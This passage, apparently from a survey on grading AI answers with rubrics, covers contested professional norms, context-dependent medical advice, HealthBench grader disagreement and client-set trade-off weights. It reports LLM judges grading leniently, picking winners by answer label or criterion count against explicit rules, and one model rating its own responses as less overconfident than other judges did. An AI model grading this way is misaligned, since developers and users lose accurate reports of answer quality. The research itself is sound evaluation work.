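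Requiring a single label for each item, even when several are reasonable, can change which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method picks the judge that agrees most with these forced labels. That judge performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts. Rating toxicity is very different from legal or medical work, so the size of the effect may differ in those fields.

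If a developer collects the spread of practitioners' answers but then scores each answer by the share of practitioners who chose it first, "valid" gets 0.6 and "not valid" gets 0.4. A training algorithm that favours higher-scoring answers will still push the model towards the majority view. Giving every tenable answer full credit prevents this, and any difference in score can then come from the reasoning criteria.

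Some uses, however, require a single rule. A company that offers a mental health chatbot has to decide how the chatbot responds when a user mentions suicide, even if three psychiatrists disagree. A panel suits this better than a vote because its members can hear each other's reasons, ask for missing facts and write a rule that every judge applies. The drawback is that an answer the panel rejects loses credit even if respected practitioners would defend it.

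A panel's ruling settles a norm only if the profession or the law gives the panel that power. The Thai Bar Council can rule on its own grading regulation. Three psychiatrists hired by a company can settle the company's policy, but not what good psychiatry is. Under German law, even an examination panel can't declare a defensible solution wrong just because its members prefer another one.

### Who decides what is defensible

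If a rubric credits any defensible position, someone still has to decide which positions are defensible. In the ten-lawyer example, a position earned credit if at least half the lawyers accepted it. If the threshold were 85%, "not valid" would lose its credit, although no lawyer had changed her mind. Guerdan and colleagues treat such a cutoff as a policy decision, and more data on the lawyers' opinions won't determine where to set it.

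German candidates can ask a court to review whether their answer was defensible. There is no such appeal when a model is graded in training or a company's product loses points on a benchmark, and the rubric author's list of acceptable positions is usually final. Publishing the list, with the reasons and the number of experts who accepted each position, would at least let other practitioners challenge it.

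An LLM judge could make the decision instead, but some evidence suggests that LLM judges miss disqualifying errors. *SoK* describes a Polish study of three model-written judgments for an exam that qualifies people to hear public-procurement appeals. An LLM judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are a small sample, but an LLM judge this lenient would probably accept many positions that no competent lawyer would defend.

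New arguments are the hardest to handle because no list can include them in advance. If an answer claims that a tenant's email was valid because her landlord had always accepted notices that way, a lawyer has to decide whether the argument is tenable before it can receive credit. *SoK* recommends flagging such answers for the examiner, who must personally decide the grade under German law anyway. The lawyer can then add the argument to the rubric, but will have to remove it if an appeals court later rules that an email is never written notice.

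## Best practice that depends on the circumstances

Practitioners often agree on what to do once they know the facts of a case. A question is context-dependent when the right answer depends on many such facts, which the user often hasn't stated. A contested norm is different because practitioners still disagree when they all have the same information.

Facts about the case are also distinct from the client's preferences. A doctor can find out whether a woman is pregnant by asking or testing, but whether she would prefer to wait before taking an antibiotic is up to her. In its guideline on bladder infections, NICE tells clinicians to consider how severe a woman's symptoms are, her risk of complications, earlier urine results and recent antibiotics, and it lists her preferences as a separate item.

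### One antibiotic, several patients

The same guideline shows how much a few facts can change the advice. Before prescribing nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for bladder infections, doctors check kidney function using the eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute.

| Patient with a bladder infection | NICE's advice on nitrofurantoin |
|---|---|
| Woman, not pregnant, eGFR of 45 or more | A first choice, for 3 days |
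| Pregnant woman, not at term, eGFR of 45 or more | The first choice, for 7 days |
| Pregnant woman at term | Avoid, because it may destroy the newborn's red blood cells |
| Man whose prostate may be infected | Not recommended, because too little of the drug is likely to reach the prostate |
| Adult with an eGFR of 30 to 44 | Only with caution, against multidrug-resistant bacteria, if the benefit outweighs the risk |

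"Take nitrofurantoin twice a day for three days" is good advice for a healthy 30-year-old who isn't pregnant and bad advice for a woman about to give birth. Two doctors who follow the guideline would agree about both patients. But if the user writes only "I have a bladder infection, what should I take?", neither doctor could tell whether the advice is right.

### Reasonable care in the circumstances

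The law of negligence has the same problem, because courts must judge conduct in situations nobody can list beforehand. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes the general American formulation, under which people are negligent if they don't exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main factors are the likelihood of harm, its potential severity, and the burden of preventing it.

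In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers whose summaries of the law are often cited by courts, approved a new formulation of the standard of care for doctors. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *a new standard of care for medical liability* (2025), it defines reasonable care as care regarded as competent among similar providers "in the same or similar circumstances". Those circumstances include the patient's condition and personal characteristics, the medical knowledge and treatments available at the time, and the resources available where the doctor works.

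Many American courts have instead asked whether a doctor did what doctors customarily do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, points out that this test can fail because patients often vary in ways that resist standardization. There may be no customary treatment for an unusual patient, so expert witnesses have to rely on their own sense of good medicine. Peters advised the drafters of the new formulation and strongly supports it, but this observation holds whichever test is better.

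A rubric author can't just copy the legal formulation. Every good answer meets the criterion "The response gives the advice a competent doctor would give in the circumstances", but it gives the LLM judge nothing specific to check. It is a standard in Kaplow's terms, so the judge has to work out what a competent doctor would advise while it is grading.

### Why general criteria run out

A developer might hope to write one detailed rubric for every question about bladder infections. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter:

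- whether the patient is male
- whether the patient is under 16
- whether she is pregnant
- whether she is at term
- whether kidney function is low
- whether there is a fever
- whether the prostate may be infected
- whether the patient recently took trimethoprim, another common antibiotic
- whether a urine test found resistant bacteria
- whether the patient's immune system is weak

Ten such facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Each further fact doubles the number, so twenty facts give more than a million.

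The true number of criteria is smaller, because some combinations are impossible (a woman can't be at term without being pregnant) and many others lead to the same advice. If each fact changed the advice independently, ten conditional criteria, such as "if the patient is at term, the response advises against nitrofurantoin", would be enough.

But facts interact. For a woman who isn't pregnant, NICE lists nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim as first choices. Low kidney function generally rules out nitrofurantoin, and recent use of trimethoprim makes resistance to it more likely. Either problem alone still leaves her one first choice, but if she has both, she may have none, and her doctor would look at the second choices, such as pivmecillinam or fosfomycin. An author checking ten facts for such interactions would have to consider 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

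Hospital records show how varied real patients are. Stokes, Guthrie and colleagues (2021), in *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions*, looked for 28 chronic conditions among everyone admitted to an English hospital in one year, leaving out maternity and a few other kinds of admission. The number of possible combinations of two or more conditions is

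2²⁸ − 29 = 268,435,427

where the 29 removes patients with one condition or none. About 2.7 million patients had at least two conditions, and between them they had 63,124 different combinations.

That is a tiny fraction of what is possible, and some combinations are common. Diabetes with high blood pressure alone accounted for 6.4% of these patients. A rubric author could get most of the frequent questions right by covering the common combinations. But combinations averaged only about 42 patients each, so many patients had a rare one. The count also leaves out pregnancy, allergies, test results and current drugs, any of which can change the advice.

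### Fixing the case

An instance-specific rubric avoids this problem because the author writes it for one patient. The task might describe a 30-year-old woman who isn't pregnant, has an eGFR of 90 and no fever, and took trimethoprim last month. Once the task also specifies the other facts, only one of the 1,024 combinations is left. The author can then write "the response recommends nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release, twice a day for three days". The judge needs no knowledge of kidney function to apply this criterion.

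The disadvantage is that expert effort grows with the number of examples, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) points out. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to Zheng and colleagues. At that rate of 9.7 criteria per conversation, the roughly 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* would need about 194,000 criteria. If physicians spent half an hour on each prompt, the work would take about 10,000 hours, and guideline changes would make some of the criteria out of date before they finished.

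Shorter rubrics would save some of that time, but they seem to lose useful detail. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the criteria marked as essential, the trained model scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics.

Developers therefore often have a language model write the rubrics, but it's hard to tell whether these are good enough. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* describes a demanding test on HealthBench, which already has expert rubrics. The researchers changed answers to pass the model-written rubric, then checked whether the answers' scores on the expert rubric rose. With rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, the expert-rubric scores didn't rise at all, even though the two sets of rubrics overlapped moderately in meaning and their scores were correlated.

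This may be because the model's criteria picked out features that tend to accompany good answers without making them good. For example, a long answer may mention both kidney function and drinking water. A rubric that rewards only the mention of water would still give long answers higher scores, but training on it wouldn't teach a model to mention kidney function. The result concerns one rubric-writing model, and others may do better, but it means developers shouldn't rely on correlation with expert scores alone.

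Experts could also get more from each case by writing two versions of it. After finishing the rubric for the 30-year-old, a physician could change the task so that she is at term, then revise only the criteria this affects. The second rubric would take much less time than one written from scratch. A model that gives both patients the same prescription would lose points on one of them, so training would direct the model's attention to the fact that changes the answer.

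### What the HealthBench grades show

Missing facts also seem to make answers harder to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas (February 2026) analyzed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians in HealthBench and found more disagreement when a conversation left something out. The marks cover 29,511 cases, and in each case physicians judged one answer against one of 34 consensus criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

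The study first used a linear mixed model to examine why some marks are "met" and others "not met". This type of regression estimates how much marks vary from one criterion to another and from one physician to another. The remaining variation is unexplained.

| Source of variation in the marks | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
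| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 15.8% arises because answers satisfy some criteria more often than others, so it isn't the share of disagreement that the criteria cause. When the researchers modelled disagreement directly, the choice of criterion accounted for 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. Consistent strictness or leniency, the 2.4%, mattered even less. Dropping the marks of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

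Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the unexplained 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgements, which overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the individual case, so even if two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, the unexplained part includes the difference between those answers.

A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between cases. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. That rate was 22.0%, so the variance is 0.11, or about 61% of the total of 0.1807. After subtracting the physicians' 2.4%, disagreement makes up about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points. The other 23 or so come from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.

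Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. It did not differ reliably between any two of the 26 medical specialties. HealthBench's labels for topics and types of criteria didn't reduce the unexplained part, and numerical representations of the texts' meaning predicted disagreement no better than chance. Physicians split more often on answers of middling quality than on clearly good or bad ones, but this is partly because quality is measured by pass rate, and an answer that splits its graders gets a middling pass rate by definition.

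### When information is missing

The link with missing information comes from the 8,526 cases that other physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty. "Genuine medical uncertainty" here means uncertainty that asking the patient more questions would not remove.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |
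| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |

An odds ratio compares how likely something is relative to its not happening:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when information was missing and 13.2% of the time with neither kind of uncertainty, or about 2.1 times as often. The corresponding odds were 0.280/0.720 = 0.389 and 0.132/0.868 = 0.152, a ratio of 2.56, which differs from the published 2.55 only through rounding. The odds ratio is higher than 2.1 because odds ratios exaggerate the difference between percentages.

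An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, but the interval for genuine medical uncertainty allows a modest effect. An odds ratio of 1.25 would mean disagreement on about 16% of cases instead of 13.2%.

In a separate set of labels covering 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation gave too little context (35.3% of cases) than when it gave enough (25.8%), an odds ratio of 1.56.

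The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. This is compatible with an odds ratio of 2.55 because the labels predict single cases poorly. Even when information was missing, physicians agreed 72% of the time.

Fixing a factor that explains only a small share of the variation can still bring a worthwhile improvement. If supplying the missing information reduced disagreement in the 3,420 affected cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, there would be about 506 fewer disagreements out of roughly 1,636, a drop of 31%, and the overall rate would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%. That is close to the best result one could expect, because it assumes that the missing information caused all of the extra disagreement. The researchers compared existing conversations and didn't test the effect of adding the missing facts, and the incomplete conversations may also have been harder to grade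 for other reasons.

In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave marks, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate real disagreement between physicians from each physician's own inconsistency, which can be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at biopsies with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Completing the scenario or crediting the question

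Suppose a task describes a woman with a bladder infection but doesn't say whether she is pregnant. Half of the physicians grading it assume that she isn't and accept an answer of three days of nitrofurantoin, while the other half fail the answer because it was given without checking. Adding a sentence about pregnancy to the task could remove this split, which ten more physicians wouldn't do. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from completing the scenario than from adding graders, but should first test this on a sample of cases.

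If every training scenario were complete, the model would never need to ask for missing facts, but real users often leave them out. HealthBench includes a set of conversations that *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes as testing whether a model notices that key information is missing and seeks the most informative context.

A rubric for the bare question "I have a bladder infection, what should I take?" might have these criteria:

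- asks whether the user is pregnant and, if so, how far along (+8)
- asks about fever (+6)
- asks about kidney disease (+4)
- recommends a particular antibiotic unconditionally (−8)

An answer that asks all three questions scores 18/18, or 1. One that simply prescribes nitrofurantoin scores −8/18, or −0.44. A third answer recommends nitrofurantoin only if the user isn't pregnant and has healthy kidneys and no fever, and otherwise tells her to see a doctor today. It scores 0 because it asks nothing, although many users would find it more helpful than three questions. The author can fix this by giving credit for "asks about pregnancy or says how it would change the advice".

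If every question earns points, the model will learn to ask too many. The factors from negligence law help decide which questions deserve credit. Asking about pregnancy deserves it because pregnancy is reasonably likely, the possible harm to the baby is serious, and the question takes only a few words. A question about the user's height doesn't, since height is unlikely to matter and overlooking it would do little harm. When someone has crushing chest pain, questions delay help, so the rubric should reward telling them to call an ambulance before asking anything.

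LLM judges may be too generous when they grade how an answer deals with missing facts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models respond. Four LLM judges then decided whether each response handled the gap appropriately, for example by asking a question or expressing suitable uncertainty. On a sample of 50 responses, the judges approved between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians, who couldn't see the judges' verdicts, approved 52% and 70%.

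Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that all four judges approved. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 marked 14% of its own responses as overconfident, while the other three judges marked 30% of them on average.

The sample is small, with only 33 different shortened conversations, and some of the deletions didn't work as intended. Afrasyab judged that 14 could still be answered from what was left. Seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, for which expressing uncertainty isn't the right test. The clinicians also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47), so part of the gap depends on which clinician one trusts. But on the 28 responses where the deletion had clearly removed clinical information, the gap between the judges and the majority of the human graders,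 who included Afrasyab, widened from 21 to 29 percentage points.

The judges had to apply one broad criterion about responding appropriately. More specific criteria, such as "Asks whether the user is pregnant", might narrow the gap because they leave much less room for leniency. Afrasyab didn't test this, and an expert would have to decide which questions matter for each prompt.

### What remains for people

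Some relevant facts are ones nobody thought to list. Suppose an elderly woman with a bladder infection can't manage her own tablets, and her carer visits only once a day. Her situation, rather than her preference, makes a twice-daily antibiotic impractical. NICE's second choices include fosfomycin, which comes as a single dose. An answer that recommends fosfomycin for this reason might be the best one, but it would lose points under a criterion that requires nitrofurantoin. A human evaluator reading the answer can recognise that the recommendation suits her, but an LLM judge that applies the criterion as written can't give credit for it.

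Adding points can also hide a fact that should outweigh everything else. Suppose a rubric for a woman at term gives 20 points for good general advice, such as taking a urine sample first and explaining when to seek help, gives 10 for recommending a suitable antibiotic, and deducts 8 for recommending nitrofurantoin. A dangerous answer that gives all the general advice but recommends nitrofurantoin scores 12/30, or 0.40, while an answer that recommends a suitable antibiotic and says nothing else scores only 10/30, or 0.33.

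The author can prevent this with a rule that sets the score to zero if the answer recommends nitrofurantoin. ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has a related rule that gives no credit to answers that meet too few of a case's 30 criteria. This rule stops an answer from earning credit for a few minor points, but it doesn't protect against a single fatal mistake, because an answer can meet 29 criteria and miss the one that matters most.

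A zero-score rule works if the author knows in advance which fact dominates, but that is often a matter of degree. For a patient with an eGFR of 38 and multidrug-resistant bacteria, NICE allows nitrofurantoin if the benefit outweighs the risk, but it gives no formula for weighing them. The answer may depend on how ill the patient is, which other drugs still work and whether the kidneys are getting worse. An author can ask a specialist to settle one fixed case, but a specialist would have to look at each new case.

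People who know all the facts can still weigh them differently. Healthcare Perspectives Blog recounts *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which a 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma that her doctors hadn't screened for. Eye specialists didn't routinely screen patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still ruled the failure to screen negligent. The harm was very unlikely but severe, and the test is quick, so the verdict depended on which of these mattered most. The American Law Institute's commentary describes the decision as a widely criticised anomaly. A rubric author grading advice for that patient would have known every relevant number and still have had to decide whether to require the test.

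## Goals that only the client can set

In *Helling v. Carey*, a court decided how to weigh a rare but severe harm against the small burden of a test. In much professional work, the client has the right to make that kind of choice. Suppose a company wants to sell a new product in a state whose licensing law may not cover it. Memo A recommends getting a written ruling from the regulator first, which would take four months. Memo B recommends launching next week under an exemption that probably applies. Both state the law and the risks correctly, but A gives the company legal certainty and B gives it speed.

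Which memo is better depends on what the company wants, so two lawyers who disagree can ask the company. They don't need the profession to settle the dispute, and more facts about the case wouldn't settle it, unlike in the example of a woman with a bladder infection.

### Where clients get their authority

The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) sets out Model Rule 1.2, a template for state rules on lawyers, along with the states' changes to it. Under the model rule, a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and must consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a case. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

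The client's authority over goals has limits. A lawyer may not help with conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may explain its legal consequences. Clients also have less control over means than over objectives. According to the comments in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on concern for other people who might be harmed. Minnesota's rule doesn't prescribe who prevails if they disagree, but the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss the lawyer. In Kansas, the lawyer chooses the means after consulting the client, so a grading criterion about who decides tactics may not work in every state.

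British doctors have similar duties under the General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*. They must explore a patient's values and priorities, and should ask what risks the patient would take to achieve a desired outcome. They shouldn't assume they know how much different outcomes matter to the patient. For example, a surgeon may know how often an operation damages the voice, but not how much a patient who sings in a choir would mind.

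A doctor must respect a patient's choice, including a refusal of recommended treatment, even if it seems unwise. But if a patient requests a treatment and the doctor still thinks, after discussing it, that it wouldn't serve the patient's needs, the General Medical Council says the doctor should not provide it.

Finance gives the customer's stated wishes less force. Under the eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, an American broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation. FindLaw's copy of the regulation, *Regulation Best Interest*, defines a customer's investment profile to include investment objectives and risk tolerance as well as facts such as age and tax status. But the *Staff Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the test of whether a recommendation meets the duty of care as "an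 objective evaluation". A retired customer's wish to double her savings in two years wouldn't by itself justify recommending that she put everything into one speculative stock.

A rubric author therefore has to separate criteria that apply whatever the client wants, such as not assisting fraud, from criteria whose importance the client can set.

### Missing trade-off weights

The two memos differ on just two criteria. Memo A meets the one for certainty and memo B meets the one for speed. If certainty counts for a share *w* of the total, speed counts for 1 − *w*. Memo A then scores *w*, memo B scores 1 − *w*, and A's lead is

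gap = *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1

Memo A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 if certainty is weighted at 0.7, and memo B wins by the same margin if it is weighted at 0.3. Even if the judge marks both criteria perfectly, it can't determine which memo is better without that weight.

The company doesn't have to give an exact weight. If it says that certainty counts for at least 0.6, the gap is at least 0.2, so memo A wins under every weight the company permits. If it says only that certainty counts for at least 0.4, the gap could range from −0.2 to 1, so either memo could win.

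Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, apply this reasoning to any number of criteria, using a method from older research on decisions with several criteria. For each criterion, *x* is how far answer A is ahead of answer B, and it is negative if A is behind:

gap = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A program calculates the smallest and largest gaps that the permitted weights allow. A wins if the smallest is above zero, and B wins if the largest is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric doesn't support a winner, because the permitted weightings don't all produce the same one.

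Suppose answers A and B are graded on four criteria, each of which may count for between 0.2 and 0.4 of the total. If A is ahead on three and B on one, A wins 0.6 to 0.4 even in its worst case, where B's criterion counts for 0.4 and the others for 0.2 each. If A is ahead on two, B is ahead on one, and they tie on the fourth, A's worst case is a 0.4 to 0.4 tie, so the rubric supports neither answer. If the client has said only that every criterion counts for something, an answer wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none.

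A client can start with a rough range and refine it later, because narrowing the range can add verdicts but can't reverse earlier ones.

In real comparisons too, people can agree on each criterion and still disagree about which answer is better overall. In MultiPref, a public dataset, four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then choose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs where all four people agreed which answer was ahead on each criterion, and each answer was ahead on at least one. On seven of these pairs, people chose opposite winners. In four of the seven, people who chose opposite winners had given identical scores on all three criteria. They may have weighted the criteria differently or cared about something the criteria left out, such as style.

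Most professional rubrics hide this problem because they already have weights. If a PRBench rubric gives certainty 8 points and speed 4, certainty gets two thirds of their combined weight, whatever the client thinks. When a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, as in the most successful version in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the weighting depends on the judge and nobody can inspect it.

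### What LLM judges do when the weights are missing

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether LLM judges pick winners that a rubric doesn't support. The tasks are simple, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. Five yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the 4,200 answer pairs, each answer meets at least one criterion that the other fails.

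In the main test, the judges received a list showing which answer was ahead on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers. They also received an explicit rule to choose a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. The rule banned majority voting. Six open models, with any reasoning mode switched off, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs in which the criteria didn't conflict. But they picked winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model.

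The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. GLM-4-9B, the model with the highest rate, chose whichever answer was labelled A both times on 766 pairs, so many of its choices reflected the label rather than the criteria. Across the six models, judges chose the same answer under both labels in 577 cases, and in every case that answer was ahead on more criteria. The instructions had banned deciding by this majority rule.

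Reasoning before answering almost eliminated the problem on such lists. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They were also correct in all 3,402 judgments without a conflict, so they weren't simply refusing to choose.

Judges did worse when they had to read the answers themselves. Under the same explicit rule, Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three reasoning judges in this test, picked a winner in 84 of 400 conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable commercial model, picked none. But when the instructions didn't say how to resolve conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400, although it could have answered that the rubric didn't determine one. In 119 cases, or 29.8% of the conflicts, it gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another. The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

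GPT-6.1-sol was far more willing to choose when one answer was ahead on more criteria:

| Criteria on which each answer was ahead | Conflicts | Winner picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the count was uneven and the model picked a winner, it picked the answer with the higher count. If the same pattern holds for legal work, how an author divides a rubric could decide the result. With one criterion for certainty and one for speed, the judge would usually decline to choose between the memos. If the author instead split speed into three criteria (the product launches this quarter, the company files nothing, and it doesn't wait for the regulator), Memo B would lead three to one and probably win, although the company's priorities hadn't changed.

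An explicit rule also doesn't help a judge that misses the conflict. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments on the 23 MultiPref pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each verdict followed from the model's own criterion scores, but those scores didn't reflect the trade-off that four people had seen. A judge that overlooks the four-month delay in memo A would choose A whatever weight the client gave to speed.

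### Whose scores the weights apply to

Even with the right weights, the verdict may not match what the client wants if someone else scored the criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref without using an LLM judge. They took one person's scores on the three criteria, picked a winner only if one answer scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none, and compared the result with that person's overall choice. Then they replaced the person's scores with the average of the other three people's scores and applied the same rule.

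In 2,707 comparisons where both methods gave a winner and the person had a clear preference, predictions from the person's own scores were wrong 16 times (0.6%), while predictions from the averages were wrong 780 times (28.8%). Using a single other person's scores on a similar set raised the error rate by about as much, so averaging itself wasn't the cause.

Better information about the person's weights couldn't have corrected those 780 errors. In each case, one answer had a higher average score on at least one criterion and a lower one on none, so it would have won under any positive weights. The person's own view of the answers differed from the averages.

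The 0.6% figure probably overstates how predictable people are, because the same person gave the criterion scores and the overall verdict and may have adjusted one to fit the other. None of these experiments used professional tasks. TradeoffBench consists of small exercises, and MultiPref compares general chatbot answers, so error rates for legal or medical advice could be higher or lower.

The lawyer is better placed to judge some criteria for the memos, such as whether a ruling would bind the regulator, and the client is better placed to judge others, such as whether four months is too long. If the client says it must launch by 1 March, any judge can check whether a memo's advice meets that date without guessing what the client would consider slow.

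Medicine has a similar safeguard against substituting other people's views for the patient's. When a patient can't decide, the General Medical Council's *Treatment and care towards the end of life* allows doctors to ask people with no legal authority over the decision what the patient would probably want. But the doctors must make clear that those people are advising, not deciding.

### Stating the goals in the task

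For a task about a fixed case, an author can include the client's goals in enough detail to show how the client weighs them. For example, the author could write that the company must launch by 1 March, can afford a fine of up to $50,000, and will not risk losing its licence to sell other products. A judge can then check each memo against the date, the possible fine and the risk to the licence. "The company wants a quick but safe solution" isn't enough, because it doesn't show how to weigh speed against safety.

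The licence condition is a veto, so it doesn't fit in a weighted sum. Pan and colleagues' method assumes that a large enough lead on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and they note that vetoes need a separate rule. The author can give a zero to any memo that puts the licence at risk, just as for a dangerous antibiotic.

To check whether a judge uses the stated goals, a developer can give it the same facts and memos twice, once for a company that needs speed and once for one that needs certainty. The preferred memo should change. A judge that chooses the more cautious memo both times may favour cautious advice regardless of the client's goals.

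Some tasks should leave the client's goals unstated, just as some should leave out facts, and give credit to a response that asks how long the company can wait or explains which memo suits which goal. Medical tasks could use as criteria the General Medical Council's duties to ask what matters to a patient and to explain the reasonable alternatives.

### Asking the client for a range

Clients may find it hard to express priorities as numbers, but they can choose between examples. Suppose a plan beats another by half a point on certainty and loses by a full point on speed, and the company still prefers it. The choice implies

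0.5*w* > 1 × (1 − *w*), so *w* > 2/3

Memo A must then win by more than 1/3. Each further choice may narrow the range.

Pan and colleagues tried to fit a fixed set of weights to the choices of each of 80 MultiPref raters. Using up to four earlier choices from each rater, they found two raters whose choices no single set of weights could fit. With up to eight choices, there were four. A rater may, for instance, give truthfulness more weight for a medical question than for a joke, which one set of weights can't represent.

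They also tested ranges on HUMAINE, another public dataset of people's comparisons of AI models. This time they set the range themselves, allowing each of four criteria a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. The table compares the resulting verdicts with people's choices, leaving out comparisons that people called a tie.

| Verdicts | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, no trade-off needed | 3,269 | 0.7% |
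| MultiPref, added by the raters' ranges | 106 | 15.1% |
| HUMAINE, no trade-off needed | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| HUMAINE, added by the researchers' range | 723 | 3.9% |

In both datasets, the added verdicts were wrong more often than the others. This would not show up in the overall error rate, because there are so few added verdicts. A developer should therefore check them separately before using them to train a model.

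The lower error rate on HUMAINE doesn't mean researchers can choose better weights than the people concerned. The datasets differ, and the HUMAINE range added only relatively easy cases, in which one answer was ahead on three criteria and behind on one.

### Withholding a verdict

If different permitted weights produce different winners, the judge or program can decline to choose one. In training, this could mean giving both memos the same reward, so that the model doesn't learn a preference the client never expressed. On a benchmark, the developer can leave out such pairs but should report how many. Otherwise, a judge could look accurate by withholding a verdict on every hard case.

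Withholding a verdict leaves many cases undecided. On HUMAINE, the rule that requires no trade-offs gave no verdict on 22% of comparisons, including ties, and using the researchers' range reduced this only to 19.5%. A company also can't put off its decision forever, because waiting for more information is a choice against speed.

The undecided cases can still show where to ask for help. When the researchers used equal weights to pick winners on HUMAINE, 487 of 26,710 verdicts contradicted a person's clear preference. The range would have withheld 2,222 verdicts, about 8% of the total. These included 263 of the errors, so asking people about only those cases would reach 54% of the mistakes. For the memos, the person to ask is the client. Another lawyer could check the legal analysis, but if she picked a winner without consulting the client, she would be choosing the weights herself.

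Pan and colleagues recommend using the LLM judge only to score the criteria and having a program apply the weights. This prevents the judge from inventing a trade-off between criteria, but it can't correct a wrong score. When GPT-6.1-sol scored the criteria without also choosing a winner, its agreement with people's scores did not improve by more than the margin of error.

### Goals that are unstated, change or affect others

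Clients sometimes leave out the goal that matters most. The company may be negotiating its own sale to a buyer who will withdraw over any open question about a licence. Memo A would then be much better, but the company may not think to mention the sale or may want to keep it secret. A lawyer who talks to the company might find out about the sale, but a judge that sees only the task and the finished memos can't.

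A client's stated goal may also be someone else's. If a patient's son answers every question for her, the preference in her notes may be his. The General Medical Council expects doctors to help patients reach their own decision, for example by making sure they can talk to the patient alone. An LLM judge that reads the notes afterwards has to take the preference as written.

Goals can also change during the work. Under the Minnesota rules, a client may authorise a lawyer in advance to take certain steps, but may revoke that authority at any time. Suppose the company first gives certainty a weight of at least 0.6. Two weeks later a competitor announces a similar product, and the company lowers the weight to 0.3. Memo B now wins by 0.7 to 0.3. A grader should judge each memo by the goals that applied when it was written, much as a broker's duty applies at the time of the recommendation. Someone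 must record when the goals changed, and on a long project a good adviser would also check for changes.

The hardest conflicts are between the client's goals and duties to others. A rubric can treat breaking a clear prohibition as an automatic fail, but borderline conduct needs judgement. The comments to the Minnesota rules distinguish analysing the legal aspects of questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime or fraud with impunity. A memo that explains the risk of launching under a doubtful exemption is ordinary legal advice, but one that explains how to hide the launch from the regulator may help the company break the law. If a memo only advises launching without publicity, a lawyer has to decide whether this is a business tactic or concealment.

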